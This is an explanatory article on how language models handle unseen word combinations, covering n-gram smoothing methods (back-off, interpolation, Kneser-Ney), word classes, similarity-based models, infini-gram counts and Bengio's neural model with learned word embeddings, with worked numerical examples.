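# Word embeddings, vector analogies and how language models handle word combinations they have not seen

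## Language models, word counts and word vectors

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, based on the words before it. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from text, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Most current language models use embeddings, partly because there are far more possible word combinations than any training text can contain.

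A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different sequences of ten words. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a model with a separate probability for each sequence would need 10^50 − 1 free parameters. Nearly all of those sequences are nonsense, but even if only one in 10^30 is acceptable English, 10^20 acceptable sequences remain, and a collection of 5 trillion words contains at most one in 20 million of them. Text is too scarce to cover much shorter sequences too. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and use a vocabulary of 29,066, according to *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026). That vocabulary allows about 844 million two-word sequences, and the works can contain at most about a thousandth of them.

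A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, called the context. It constantly has to do this for unseen contexts, which are sequences of known words that never occur in its training text. Unseen words are a separate problem, which current models mostly avoid by splitting text into tokens. These can be whole words, parts of words or single letters. Any new word then becomes a sequence of familiar tokens, but the sequence can still be new.

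### Next-word probability and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A good model gives *blue* or *clear* a fairly high probability here and *refrigerator* a very low one. The notation for such a next-word probability is P(blue | the water of Walden Pond is so beautifully), where the bar means "given". Multiplying next-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence, by what mathematicians call the chain rule:

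P(w₁ w₂ w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂)

and so on for longer sequences. One consequence is that a single zero anywhere makes the whole product zero.

Neural language models do not compute these probabilities directly. They first compute a score y for every word in the vocabulary, which may be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

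P(word i | context) = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + ... + e^(y_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Take three words with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every word gets something above zero, even after a context that never occurred in training. Whether it gets a *sensible* amount depends on the scores, and softmax has no influence on those.

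Researchers fit the model to one body of text, the training text, and measure how good its probabilities are on another, the test text. The two must not overlap. If the training text includes test sentences (data contamination), the model gives those sentences artificially high probabilities. Most researchers also keep a third body of text, the development set, for comparing versions of a model as they work, because repeated checks against the test text would gradually tune the model to it.

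The usual measure is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability that the model gives to the words that actually come next. For a test text of N words it is

perplexity = (1 / P(w₁ w₂ ... w_N))^(1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100. So does a model that gives one right word a probability of 1/10 and the next 1/1,000, because perplexity uses the geometric mean of the probabilities. Lower is better, and a perfect model would score 1.

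Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If the model gives each colour a probability of 1/3, its perplexity is 3 on any text. If it gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" falls to 1.89. They also trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

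Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, tested on the same text. Perplexity is also an average over the whole test text, which shares many short sequences with the training text, such as *of the* and *in a*. A model can get a good perplexity largely by predicting those sequences well. Measuring how well it predicts words in unseen contexts requires scoring those contexts separately.

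### One-hot codes and distributed representations

A network works on numbers, so each word needs a numerical code. The simplest is the one-hot code, a list as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In a three-word vocabulary, *cat* might be (1, 0, 0), *dog* (0, 1, 0) and *refrigerator* (0, 0, 1). Any two words are equally far apart under this code, so *cat* is no nearer to *dog* than to *refrigerator*.

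A vector is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Both vectors in this example have length 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1. Any two different one-hot vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.

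The alternative is a distributed representation, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines as a scheme in which many computing elements together represent each item, and each element takes part in representing many items. The paper's main argument for this scheme is that it helps a network generalise. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations generalises in this way without any extra mechanism.

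A toy calculation shows how similar word vectors let a network extend a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas. Let the vector for chimpanzees be (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for gorillas (0.6, 0.8). The network scores "likes onions" by the dot product of an animal's vector with a pair of weights that start at (0, 0). One training step on "chimpanzees like onions" adds the chimpanzee vector to the weights, which become (0.8, 0.6). The score for chimpanzees is now 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The score for gorillas is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, though the training data contained nothing about gorillas. With the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same step would have left the score for gorillas at 0.

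The transfer happens even when it is wrong, as it would be if only chimpanzees liked onions. Hinton and colleagues discuss this case. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections weaken the link between onions and whatever the ape vectors have in common, so the prediction that gorillas like onions becomes weaker again. Vectors at right angles would prevent all such interference between items, but they would also prevent all generalisation.

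People often confuse this claim with a second one. The first is that similar words lie close to each other, so what a model learns about one carries over to the other. The second is that equal relations between words appear as equal differences between their vectors, so that king − man + woman lands near queen. Nearness alone does not imply the second claim, so it needs separate evidence.

### Learning the vectors

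Somebody had to choose the vectors in the onion example by hand, whereas the network in Hinton's (1986) *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* learned its own. The data were two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts such as who Colin's aunts are. Each person entered the network as a one-hot code, so the input contained no information about who resembled whom. The network compressed that code into six units, then combined the result with the relationship in question to produce an answer. Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts by back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts that connection accordingly.

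The six-number codes the network learned had an interpretable structure. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. Most units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place on the other tree had very similar codes. The network got all four of the facts Hinton had held back right in one run, and three in a second run with different starting weights.

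Eight answers are a very small test, and the two family trees had the same structure, which made transfer about as easy as it can be. The held-out facts were still harder than they look, because during training the person in each question had appeared with other people but never with the right answer. A method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore have tended to favor wrong answers.

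Four years later, *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) applied the same idea to word order. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 15 templates and a vocabulary of 29 words, coded each word as a one-hot vector, and trained a network to predict each next word. At each step, the network also received its own 150 internal values from the previous step, which served as its memory. Elman then averaged these values over all occurrences of each word and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from other animals.

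The experiment has two weaknesses. The categories that the network recovered were already in the templates used to generate the sentences. Averaging may also have exaggerated the result, a concern Elman credits to Tony Plate. The network's internal values depend heavily on the preceding words, and words in the same category tend to follow similar words, so their averages will be similar partly for that reason. Elman also compared the network's predictions with the true frequencies of the possible next words and found a mean cosine of 0.916, but he used the training sentences and did not test unseen sequences.

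Elman's internal values are an early example of what researchers now call contextual vectors, or hidden states, which a model computes anew each time a word occurs. A static vector is the same wherever the word occurs. Large language models contain both kinds. The survey *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen, 2026) describes their embedding layer as typically a fixed lookup table whose vectors pass into the rest of the network.

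### Two uses of counts

The usual explanation for why text alone can reveal which words are similar is the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, observed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same sentences, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of theirs, and proposed that the difference in surroundings roughly measures the difference in meaning. The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed a related idea in 1957 when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Researchers tend to cite the two together, although Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that they disagreed about what counts as company. Harris meant the surrounding language, which is also what word vectors learned from text are based on, while Firth included the social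 situation in which people speak as well.

The raw material for measuring company is the co-occurrence count, the number of times two words appear within a few positions of each other. Raw counts favour common words, since *the* occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the actual rate of co-occurrence with the rate that chance would produce:

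PMI(x, y) = ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Suppose one word has a frequency of 1% and another of 0.1%. By chance, they would make up 0.001% of neighbouring pairs. If they actually make up 0.005%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative value means that the words occur together less often than chance predicts. Brunila and LaViolette trace PMI to Robert Fano's work of 1961. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, based a measure of word association on mutual information. The standard method at the time was to test a few thousand people on a few hundred words. Church and Hanks could use a computer to estimate associations for tens of thousands of words from text.

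Word counts can be used to predict the next word or to compare words. A count-based language model predicts the next word from how often it has followed the preceding ones. In a collection of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin describe, *i* occurs 2,533 times and *want* follows it 827 times, so the model gives *want* a probability of 0.33 after *i*. The main type is the n-gram model, which uses counts of sequences of n words. It relies on exact matches, so it has to fall back on shorter sequences when the context is new. One can also treat the whole row of counts for *i*, which lists how often each word follows it, as a vector and compare it with the rows for other words. Words that occur with similar words have vectors that are close together, but these vectors don't predict the next word by themselves.

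Nguyen and colleagues note that early surveys divided embeddings into "count-based" and "prediction-based" ones. Both are kinds of word vector, so an n-gram model is neither, even though it uses counts. An n-gram table cannot relate a word to similar words, but vectors made from counts can. Such vectors do not guarantee a better language model, though. Bengio and colleagues tried feeding their network fixed vectors derived from co-occurrence counts, without success, and did better when the network learned its vectors while learning to predict words. They also mention that Bellegarda had success with count-derived vectors in 1997, using them to track the topic of a text and adjust an n-gram model to it.

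## Predicting from counts, and what happens at an unseen context

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. A 2-gram model, or bigram model, uses one preceding word, so it replaces P(blue | the water of Walden Pond is so beautifully) with P(blue | beautifully). The simplest way to estimate such a probability is to divide two counts:

P(w | v) = C(v w) / C(v)

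Here v is the context, w is the next word, and C is the number of times a word or sequence occurs in the training text. The context is two words long in a 3-gram model and three words long in a 4-gram model. The formula gives the relative-frequency estimate. No other set of probabilities makes the training text more likely, but this estimate assigns no probability to sequences that don't occur in that text.

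In an example training text, *sleeps* makes up 1% of the words. *Cat* occurs 10 times and is followed by *sleeps* 8 times, so the estimated probability of *sleeps* after *cat* is 8/10 = 0.8. *Dog* occurs 5 times and *Tuesday* also occurs, but *sleeps* never follows either word, so its estimated probability after each is 0.

A zero probability after *dog* is clearly wrong, and a single one makes the perplexity of a whole test text infinite. Goodman (2001) points out in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* that a speech recogniser can never output a word with probability 0, however clear the sound is. Longer contexts can leave the model with no estimate at all. If a 3-gram model has to predict the word after *dog sleeps*, both counts in the formula are 0, so it gives 0/0.

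Zero counts are common even with a lot of text. Brown, deSouza and colleagues at IBM counted word sequences in 366 million words of English, with a vocabulary of 260,741 (*Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, 1992). Of about 68 billion possible word pairs, 14.5 million occurred. Of the 1.8 × 10^16 possible three-word sequences, 75 million occurred, 54 million of them only once.

We can estimate how often a new text will contain a sequence absent from the training text by counting the sequences that occurred there only once. If the single occurrence of such a sequence were removed, the sequence would be new to the rest of the training text. Of the 366 million occurrences of three-word sequences, 54 million, or 14.7%, are the only occurrence of their sequence, so about one in seven three-word sequences in a new text should be absent from the training text. For pairs, the figure is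 2.2%.

### Back-off

Smoothing methods take some probability away from sequences that occurred and give it to sequences that did not. The crudest method adds 1 to every count, which takes away far too much. In the restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, it cuts the probability of *to* after *want* from 0.66 to 0.26, because *want* occurs only 927 times and the method adds 1,446 counts after it, one for each word in the vocabulary.

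A better method has to decide how much to take and how to share it out. Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, took the amount from a formula that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It replaces a count r with a slightly smaller one:

r* = (r + 1) × n(r + 1) / n(r)

where n(r) is the number of different sequences that occurred exactly r times. With the three-word counts of Brown and colleagues, a sequence that occurred once counts as 0.34 occurrences, and one that occurred twice counts as 1.19. The smallest counts lose most because they are the least reliable. Goodman's example is a text with 20 instances of *party on*, one of them in an invitation to a party on Stan Chen's birthday. Relative frequency makes *Stan* the next word one time in 20, which is surely far too high. Katz left counts above about 5 as they were.

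To share out the freed probability, Katz's model falls back on a shorter context, a procedure called back-off. For word pairs the rule is:

P(w | v) = C*(v w) / C(v), if the pair v w occurred

P(w | v) = α(v) × P(w), if it did not

C* is the reduced count, P(w) is based on how common w is overall, and α(v) is the factor that makes the probabilities after v add up to 1. With longer contexts, the rule applies repeatedly. For *the old dog sleeps*, a 4-gram model looks for the whole sequence, then for *old dog sleeps*, then for *dog sleeps*. If it finds none of these, it uses the frequency of *sleeps*.

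Katz tested the method on 100 sentences after training on about 750,000 words of office correspondence. With back-off, the 3-gram model had a perplexity of 88, against 89 and 91 for two competing methods. The advantage was tiny, and Katz mainly argued that back-off was easier to build and use. For very large collections, researchers often use a simpler version called stupid backoff. It skips the discounting and multiplies the shorter context's score by a fixed factor, usually 0.4, so the scores no longer add up to 1. In the example, *sleeps* would score 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 after either *dog* or *Tuesday*.

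### Interpolation

Back-off consults the shorter context only when the longer sequence is missing. Interpolation, which Brown and colleagues credit to work by Jelinek and Mercer in 1980, always mixes the two:

P(w | v) = λ × C(v w) / C(v) + (1 − λ) × P(w)

The reason for mixing is that a sequence that occurred once or twice gives a poor estimate too, and the shorter context still contains useful information about it. With λ = 0.8, the example gives:

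| Context | Relative frequency of *sleeps* | After interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.642 |
| *dog* | 0 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| *Tuesday* | 0 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |

The zeros are gone, but *dog sleeps* is no more probable than *Tuesday sleeps*.

Researchers choose λ on held-out text, because on the training text the best value would always be 1, since relative frequencies fit that text best. The weight can also vary with the context, because a context that occurred 1,000 times gives better estimates than one that occurred twice. Brown and colleagues used 1,782 sets of weights, chosen by how often the two preceding words had occurred together. *Nacrith* (2026), a text compressor, sets the weight for a context that occurred n times to n/(n + 5).

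Under that rule *dog*, with 5 occurrences, has a weight of 0.5, and *dog sleeps* gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If *Tuesday* occurred 20 times, its weight would be 0.8 and *Tuesday sleeps* would stay at 0.002. This puts the two sequences in the right order, but only because *dog* is the rarer word. If *Tuesday* were rarer, *Tuesday sleeps* would be more probable.

### Kneser-Ney smoothing

Both methods fall back on the overall frequency of the next word, and this can mislead. Goodman's example is *Francisco*. It is a fairly common word in American news, so a back-off model gives it a fairly high probability after *on*, although it occurs almost exclusively after *San*. Kneser-Ney smoothing, named after Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney, replaces the number of times a word occurs with the number of different words it follows:

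P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − D, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × N(w) / N

N(w) is the number of different words that occur immediately before w, and N is the number of different word pairs in the text. D is a fixed discount between 0 and 1, which researchers tune on held-out text. The weight λ(v) is the total probability that the discounts removed, which equals D times the number of different words that follow v, divided by C(v).

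Suppose *Francisco* and *Tuesday* each occur 500 times in a text of a million words with 200,000 different word pairs, so each has an overall frequency of 0.0005. If *Francisco* follows only 2 different words and *Tuesday* follows 60, their values of N(w)/N are 0.00001 and 0.0003. In a new context, *Tuesday* is therefore 30 times as probable as *Francisco*.

Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods across sizes of training text and lengths of context in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. Goodman reports that in their later, fuller comparison, the interpolated form of Kneser-Ney and small variants of it beat all the other methods. It also works better with long contexts. Katz's method worked best with sequences of about three words and got worse beyond that, because longer sequences produce more counts of 1, which back-off handles badly. Kneser-Ney kept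 improving with longer sequences, but only slightly. Goodman tried sequences of up to 20 words on training texts of up to 284 million words. With the largest text, going from five words to six lowered perplexity by a little over 1%, and adding a seventh lowered it by half as much. With 100,000 words of training text, sequences longer than three words brought no improvement.

Kneser-Ney does not distinguish *dog* from *Tuesday* either. N(sleeps) depends on *sleeps* alone, and λ(v) depends on how many different words have followed v, whatever those words are.

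### What shortening the context leaves out

Every smoothed n-gram model gives unseen word sequences a probability, often a reasonable one, so the common claim that count models cannot generalise to them is false if taken literally. Bengio and colleagues describe the process as "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces that occurred often in training. A 4-gram model that has never processed *the old brown dog* can still use what followed *brown dog* or *dog*, so it generalises between contexts that end in the same words.

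The model cannot generalise between contexts that end in different words. Under Katz's rule, a pair that did not occur has probability α(v) × P(w), where α(v) depends on the context but is the same for all the missing words. If neither *sleeps* nor *evaporates* has ever followed *dog*, the model ranks them by overall frequency, and it ranks them in the same order after *Tuesday* and every other word that neither has followed. What the text contains about cats does not change the order after *dog* in particular.

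Some count models can shorten the context by dropping a word from the middle. Goodman gives the example of *show John a good*, which may never have occurred in the training text even though *show Stan a good time* did. Ordinary back-off drops words from the left until only *a good* remains, which gives little information about the next word. A skipping model drops *John* and keeps *show ... a good*, after which *time* is likely. This helps when the skipped word is a name that hardly matters to the prediction. But the model ignores which word it skipped, so it treats *Stan* as no closer a substitute for *John* than any other word.

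### Word classes

One way to add similarity is to sort words into classes and count classes instead of words. In the method of Brown and colleagues each word belongs to exactly one class, and for pairs the estimate is:

P(w | v) = P(class of w | class of v) × P(w | class of w)

Suppose *cat* and *dog* share one class and *sleeps* has a class of its own. The animal class occurs 15 times, and *sleeps* follows it 8 times, so the probability of *sleeps* after *dog* is 8/15 ≈ 0.53. The counts for *cat* have changed the prediction for *dog*. The probability of *Tuesday*, which is in another class, stays at 0 before smoothing.

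The same step lowers the estimate for *cat* from 0.8 to 0.53, because the model now treats the two animals as the same context. It also overrides some evidence about dogs. If *sleeps* followed *dog* 53% of the time, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing *dog* five times in a row without *sleeps* after it. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried mixing the class estimate with the ordinary word estimate.

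Their program found the classes from the text. It began with a separate class for each word and repeatedly merged the two classes whose merger least reduced the average mutual information between neighbouring classes. (This is the average PMI of adjacent classes, weighted by how often each pair of classes occurs.) Merging two words reduces it only slightly if the same kinds of words come before and after them. Afterwards the program moved single words between classes wherever this raised the average. This procedure was too slow for the full vocabulary of 260,741 words, so the program gave each of the 1,000 most frequent words its own class, then added the remaining words one at a time, merging two classes after each addition.

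Many of the 1,000 classes look sensible. One contains the days of the week, another the months, and a third consists of *that* and its misspellings *tha* and *theat*. Others are odd, such as the class that puts *little* with *prima* and *moment's*, or the one that puts *Minister* with *mover*. Using classes cut the share of three-word sequences in new text that would get an estimate of zero from 14.7% to 3.8%. Prediction improved much less. On a separate collection of a million words, perplexity was 244 for the word model, 271 for the class model and 236 for a mixture of the two. The class model gives estimates for sequences the word model has not seen, but it is less precise elsewhere, including where the word counts were already good enough.

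Part of the loss comes from treating words in a class as interchangeable except for their overall frequency. *Thursday* and *Friday* occur in very similar surroundings, but Brown and colleagues note that people rarely thank God that it's Thursday or worry about Thursday the 13th. Goodman points out a sharper problem with *a* and *an*. They can follow the same words, so they belong in the same class when the model is predicting them, but very few words can follow both, so they belong in different classes when they are the context. A model with one class per word can't do both, so some models use two sets of classes, one for the context and one for the next word.

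A word vector avoids the choice because it can be similar to another vector in some respects and different in others. A class label is equivalent to a one-hot code with a position for each class, so words in the same class have identical codes, and words in different classes have codes with nothing in common, even if both are plural nouns. Ten yes-or-no features, such as "plural" or "animate", distinguish 1,024 kinds of word. A vector needs ten numbers to represent them, and a network can apply what it learns about plurals to every plural word. A class model would need 1,024 classes, with separate counts for each of the 512 plural ones.

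### Borrowing from the most similar words

Another count-based method gives each word its own set of neighbours, so that no fixed classes are necessary. Dagan, Lee and Pereira, in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, kept Katz's treatment of pairs that occurred and changed what the model falls back on when a pair is missing. Instead of the overall frequency of w, it mainly uses a weighted average of how often w follows words similar to v:

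P_sim(w | v) = [ W(v, v₁) × P(w | v₁) + W(v, v₂) × P(w | v₂) + ... ] / [ W(v, v₁) + W(v, v₂) + ... ]

The words v₁, v₂ and so on are the nearest neighbours of v, and the weight W is larger for closer neighbours. Suppose the neighbours of *dog* are *cat*, with weight 0.3, and *horse*, with weight 0.1, and that *sleeps* follows *cat* with probability 0.8 and *horse* with probability 0.2. The weighted average is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.65, which the model scales by α(dog). The neighbours of *Tuesday* are presumably other weekdays, which *sleeps* rarely follows.

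To find neighbours, Dagan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words that follow each word, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(v, v′) = sum over all w of P(w | v) × log [ P(w | v) / P(w | v′) ]

D is 0 if v and v′ have the same next-word probabilities and grows as these diverge. The weight was 10^(−4D), which falls tenfold each time D rises by 0.25. The best version used up to 60 neighbours, and its prediction combined their average (85%) with overall word frequency (15%).

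The similarity model was built from 40.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. In the test text, 10.6% of the word pairs were unseen, and on those pairs perplexity was 20% lower than with ordinary back-off. Over the whole test it fell by only 2.4%, from 237.4 to 231.7, because the method changes nothing for the other 89.4% of pairs. In a speech recognition test, exactly one of the two models was right on 96 words, the similarity model on 64 of them and back-off on 32.

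A further experiment removed the help that back-off gets from word frequency. The researchers collected pairs of verbs and their object nouns from 44 million words of news and tested models only on pairs absent from the training data. For each noun, a model had to choose between the true verb and another verb of about the same frequency. Katz's back-off was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The similarity-based methods did almost 40% better. Ordinary back-off does not use similarity between words, which is nearly the only information available when frequency doesn't help.

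The method is weak because its similarities come from the same sparse counts as its predictions. A word that occurs only five times, like *dog* in the example, gives little basis for finding its neighbours. Katz found that discarding all sequences that occurred only once did no harm to back-off and saved a good deal of memory, but when Dagan and colleagues discarded such pairs, the similarity-based methods became noticeably worse. The four words nearest to *guy* stayed in the same order, but the next six changed.

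### Does more text solve the problem?

More text should make similarity less important, since fewer sequences are missing. Goodman found this for word classes. The best class model lowered perplexity by about 13% with small training texts but only about 7% with the largest one. Researchers can now test whether enough text removes the need for similarity altogether, using collections thousands of times larger than Goodman's.

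*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can be used to count sequences of any length. A conventional table of these sequences would need at least 2 quadrillion entries. The index instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. In "the dog saw the cat", the sorted positions are 5 (*cat*), 2 (*dog saw ...*), 3 (*saw the ...*), 4 (*the cat*) and 1 (*the dog ...*). All occurrences of a sequence are therefore next to each other. Here, *the* takes up the last two places in the list, so it occurs twice. To count a sequence, a program finds the first and last places it takes up, and each search halves the remaining list at every step. A count takes about 20 milliseconds on average, even for sequences of 1,000 tokens.

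The ∞-gram model, which is based on this index, finds the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the training text and uses the relative frequencies of the words that came next. It shortens the context only when that context never occurs in the training text, whereas Katz's model also shortens it when the context occurs but the next word never follows it. The ∞-gram model needs no discounting because all its probabilities come from one context and already add up to 1. But it again gives zero probability to any word that never followed that context, so Liu and colleagues do not calculate a perplexity for the model on its own.

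The test measured how often the model correctly guesses the next token in human-written text. A guess counted as correct if the model gave the true token a probability above 0.5. The training text had 360 billion tokens after documents that overlapped heavily with the test text were removed.

| Model and tokens tested | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model, all tokens | 29% |
| ∞-gram model, all tokens | 47% |
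| ∞-gram model, where at least 15 preceding tokens match | over 75% |
| ∞-gram model, where the matching context has only one continuation in the training text | 75% |

Long matches are very informative, but the median match was only 6 tokens, and tokens are often parts of words. The model did well at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as *College* after *Trinity*. It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on what the passage is about. Even with 360 billion tokens to search, it predicted more than half of all tokens incorrectly.

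Exact matches can improve a neural model's predictions. Mixing in the ∞-gram model's predictions, with a weight that depended on whether the match had a single continuation, lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 from 22.86 to 13.58. With 1.8 trillion tokens to search, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95. The ∞-gram model was also right on more than 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2 gave very low probabilities.

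These gains shrink on newer text. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 13B on Wikipedia articles written after both training collections, a fixed mixture closed between 0% and 6% of the gap to a perfect perplexity of 1, depending on the month. On the original test text, the same model with the same 1.8 trillion tokens closed 23% of the gap. The two tests use different kinds of text, so they are not strictly comparable, but part of the larger gain probably came from passages that repeat or closely resemble something in the index. A mixture that set the weight separately for each token closed 3% to 20% of the gap on the new articles. The ∞-gram component could harm open-ended writing, because it sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens and led the model off course.

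The gain from mixing grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling of the text added about the same gain. That is slow compared with how quickly the number of possible sequences grows with length. A larger collection makes exact matches longer and more frequent, but the counts for *cat* still don't help with a prediction about *dog*.

Later work has mostly reduced the storage needed for counting or used the counts for other purposes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text with a compressed index 44% the size of the text, whereas the original index was several times larger than its text. Searches are slower, and it is a search tool, not a new language model. The researchers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into web text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data,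 and Scale* (2025) uses infini-gram counts with stupid backoff to check how closely neural models' predictions match those of 1-gram to 5-gram models. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) returns to the missing similarity between words and uses word embeddings to smooth n-gram models.

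## Building a neural language model that carries what it learns from one word to another

A similarity-based count model first finds which words are alike, then uses the counts for one word to estimate probabilities for similar words. The network that Bengio and colleagues built in 2003 learns which words are alike and how to use those similarities at the same time. It has a vector for every word and a set of weights that turn the vectors of the preceding words into next-word probabilities. Training adjusts the vectors and weights to make the training text as probable as possible. The vectors for *cat* and *dog* become similar because the same words tend to follow them, without anyone labelling the two words as similar.

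### The architecture

The network stores its word vectors in a table, C, with one row per word and m numbers in each row (m was 30, 60 or 100 in the experiments). It looks up the row for each of the n − 1 context words and concatenates the rows, joining them end to end into one list, x. Suppose m is 2, *cat* has the vector (1.0, 0.2) and *the* has (0.1, 0.5). After *the cat*, x is (1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5), with the most recent word first. Concatenation preserves word order, since *cat the* would give a different list.

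The network then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

H is a grid of weights that produces h weighted sums of the numbers in x. The network adds a constant from the list d to each sum, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. These h values form the hidden layer, and the weights in U turn them into one score per word. The optional term Wx connects the word vectors directly to the scores, and b gives each word a starting score that does not depend on the context. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

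Without the hidden layer, the scores would be b + Wx, and each context word would make the same contribution regardless of the others. The hidden layer lets a word's contribution depend on the other words, so the network can learn that *hot* before *dog* changes what is likely to come next.

Every position in the context uses the same table, so when training adjusts the row for *cat* as the last word of a context, the network also uses the adjusted row when *cat* is three words back. The weights in H and W are different for each position.

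The total number of adjustable parameters is

|V|(1 + nm + h) + h(1 + (n − 1)m)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. One network had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, five context words (n = 6), 100 numbers per word and 60 hidden values, which comes to 11.9 million parameters. A table with a probability for every possible six-word sequence would need about 3.4 × 10^25 entries. One more context word adds 1.8 million parameters to the network, but it makes the table 17,964 times larger. An n-gram model avoids such a table only by leaving out the sequences that never occurred.

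The network is compact, but it needs more computing time than an n-gram model. An n-gram model can look up a single probability, while the network has to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary before softmax can give any of them a probability. Computing these scores took about 99.7% of the arithmetic, and five passes through 14 million words of news took about three weeks on 40 processors.

### From one sentence to its neighbours

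Bengio and colleagues wanted a model trained on text containing *The cat is walking in the bedroom* to give *A dog was running in a room* almost the same probability, because the words in matching positions have similar roles. The network can do this if similar words have nearby vectors and a small change in the vectors causes only a small change in the probabilities.

Six of the seven words in the first sentence have a substitute in the second (*in* stays the same). Choosing between the two words at each of these positions gives 2^6 = 64 sentences. Four options at each position would give 4,096. One training sentence can therefore affect the probabilities of a very large number of others, and that number grows with sentence length, as the number of possible sequences does.

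The model is smooth if a small change in x changes the probabilities only slightly. The formula for y consists of weighted sums and tanh, whose slope is never greater than 1, so a small change in x cannot make the scores jump. The size of the change still depends on the weights, and if they are very large, *cat* and *dog* could have nearby vectors but quite different predictions. Bengio and colleagues added a penalty for large weights during training, which favours smoother functions, but a network can still learn to separate two similar words if the training text contains enough evidence that they are used differently.

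The cat-and-dog argument works better for the words in the context than for the word the network is predicting. Table C supplies vectors only for context words, while each possible next word has its own separate weights in U and W. Training on *in the bedroom* makes *bedroom* more likely after *in the* and tends to make the other words, including *room*, less likely there. *Room* becomes likely only if it has itself occurred after similar contexts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not use similarities between the words it predicts. In a shorter paper from 2000, Bengio and colleagues had also tried a version in which each candidate next word entered the network as a vector from the table, but the version with separate weights did about 2% better. Some later models use the same vectors for context words and predicted words.

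Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022) formalized the argument with an artificial language in *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*. Each word belongs to a concept, such as dairy or vegetable, and the task is to classify sentences by their sequence of concepts. Some sequences are rare. One might appear in training only as *cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek*, while the test sentence is *butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce*, which has the same sequence of concepts but a different word in every position. If all the words in a concept have the same vector, the classifier receives the same input for both sentences, so it gets the test sentence right. A network can learn which words belong together from the more common sequences.

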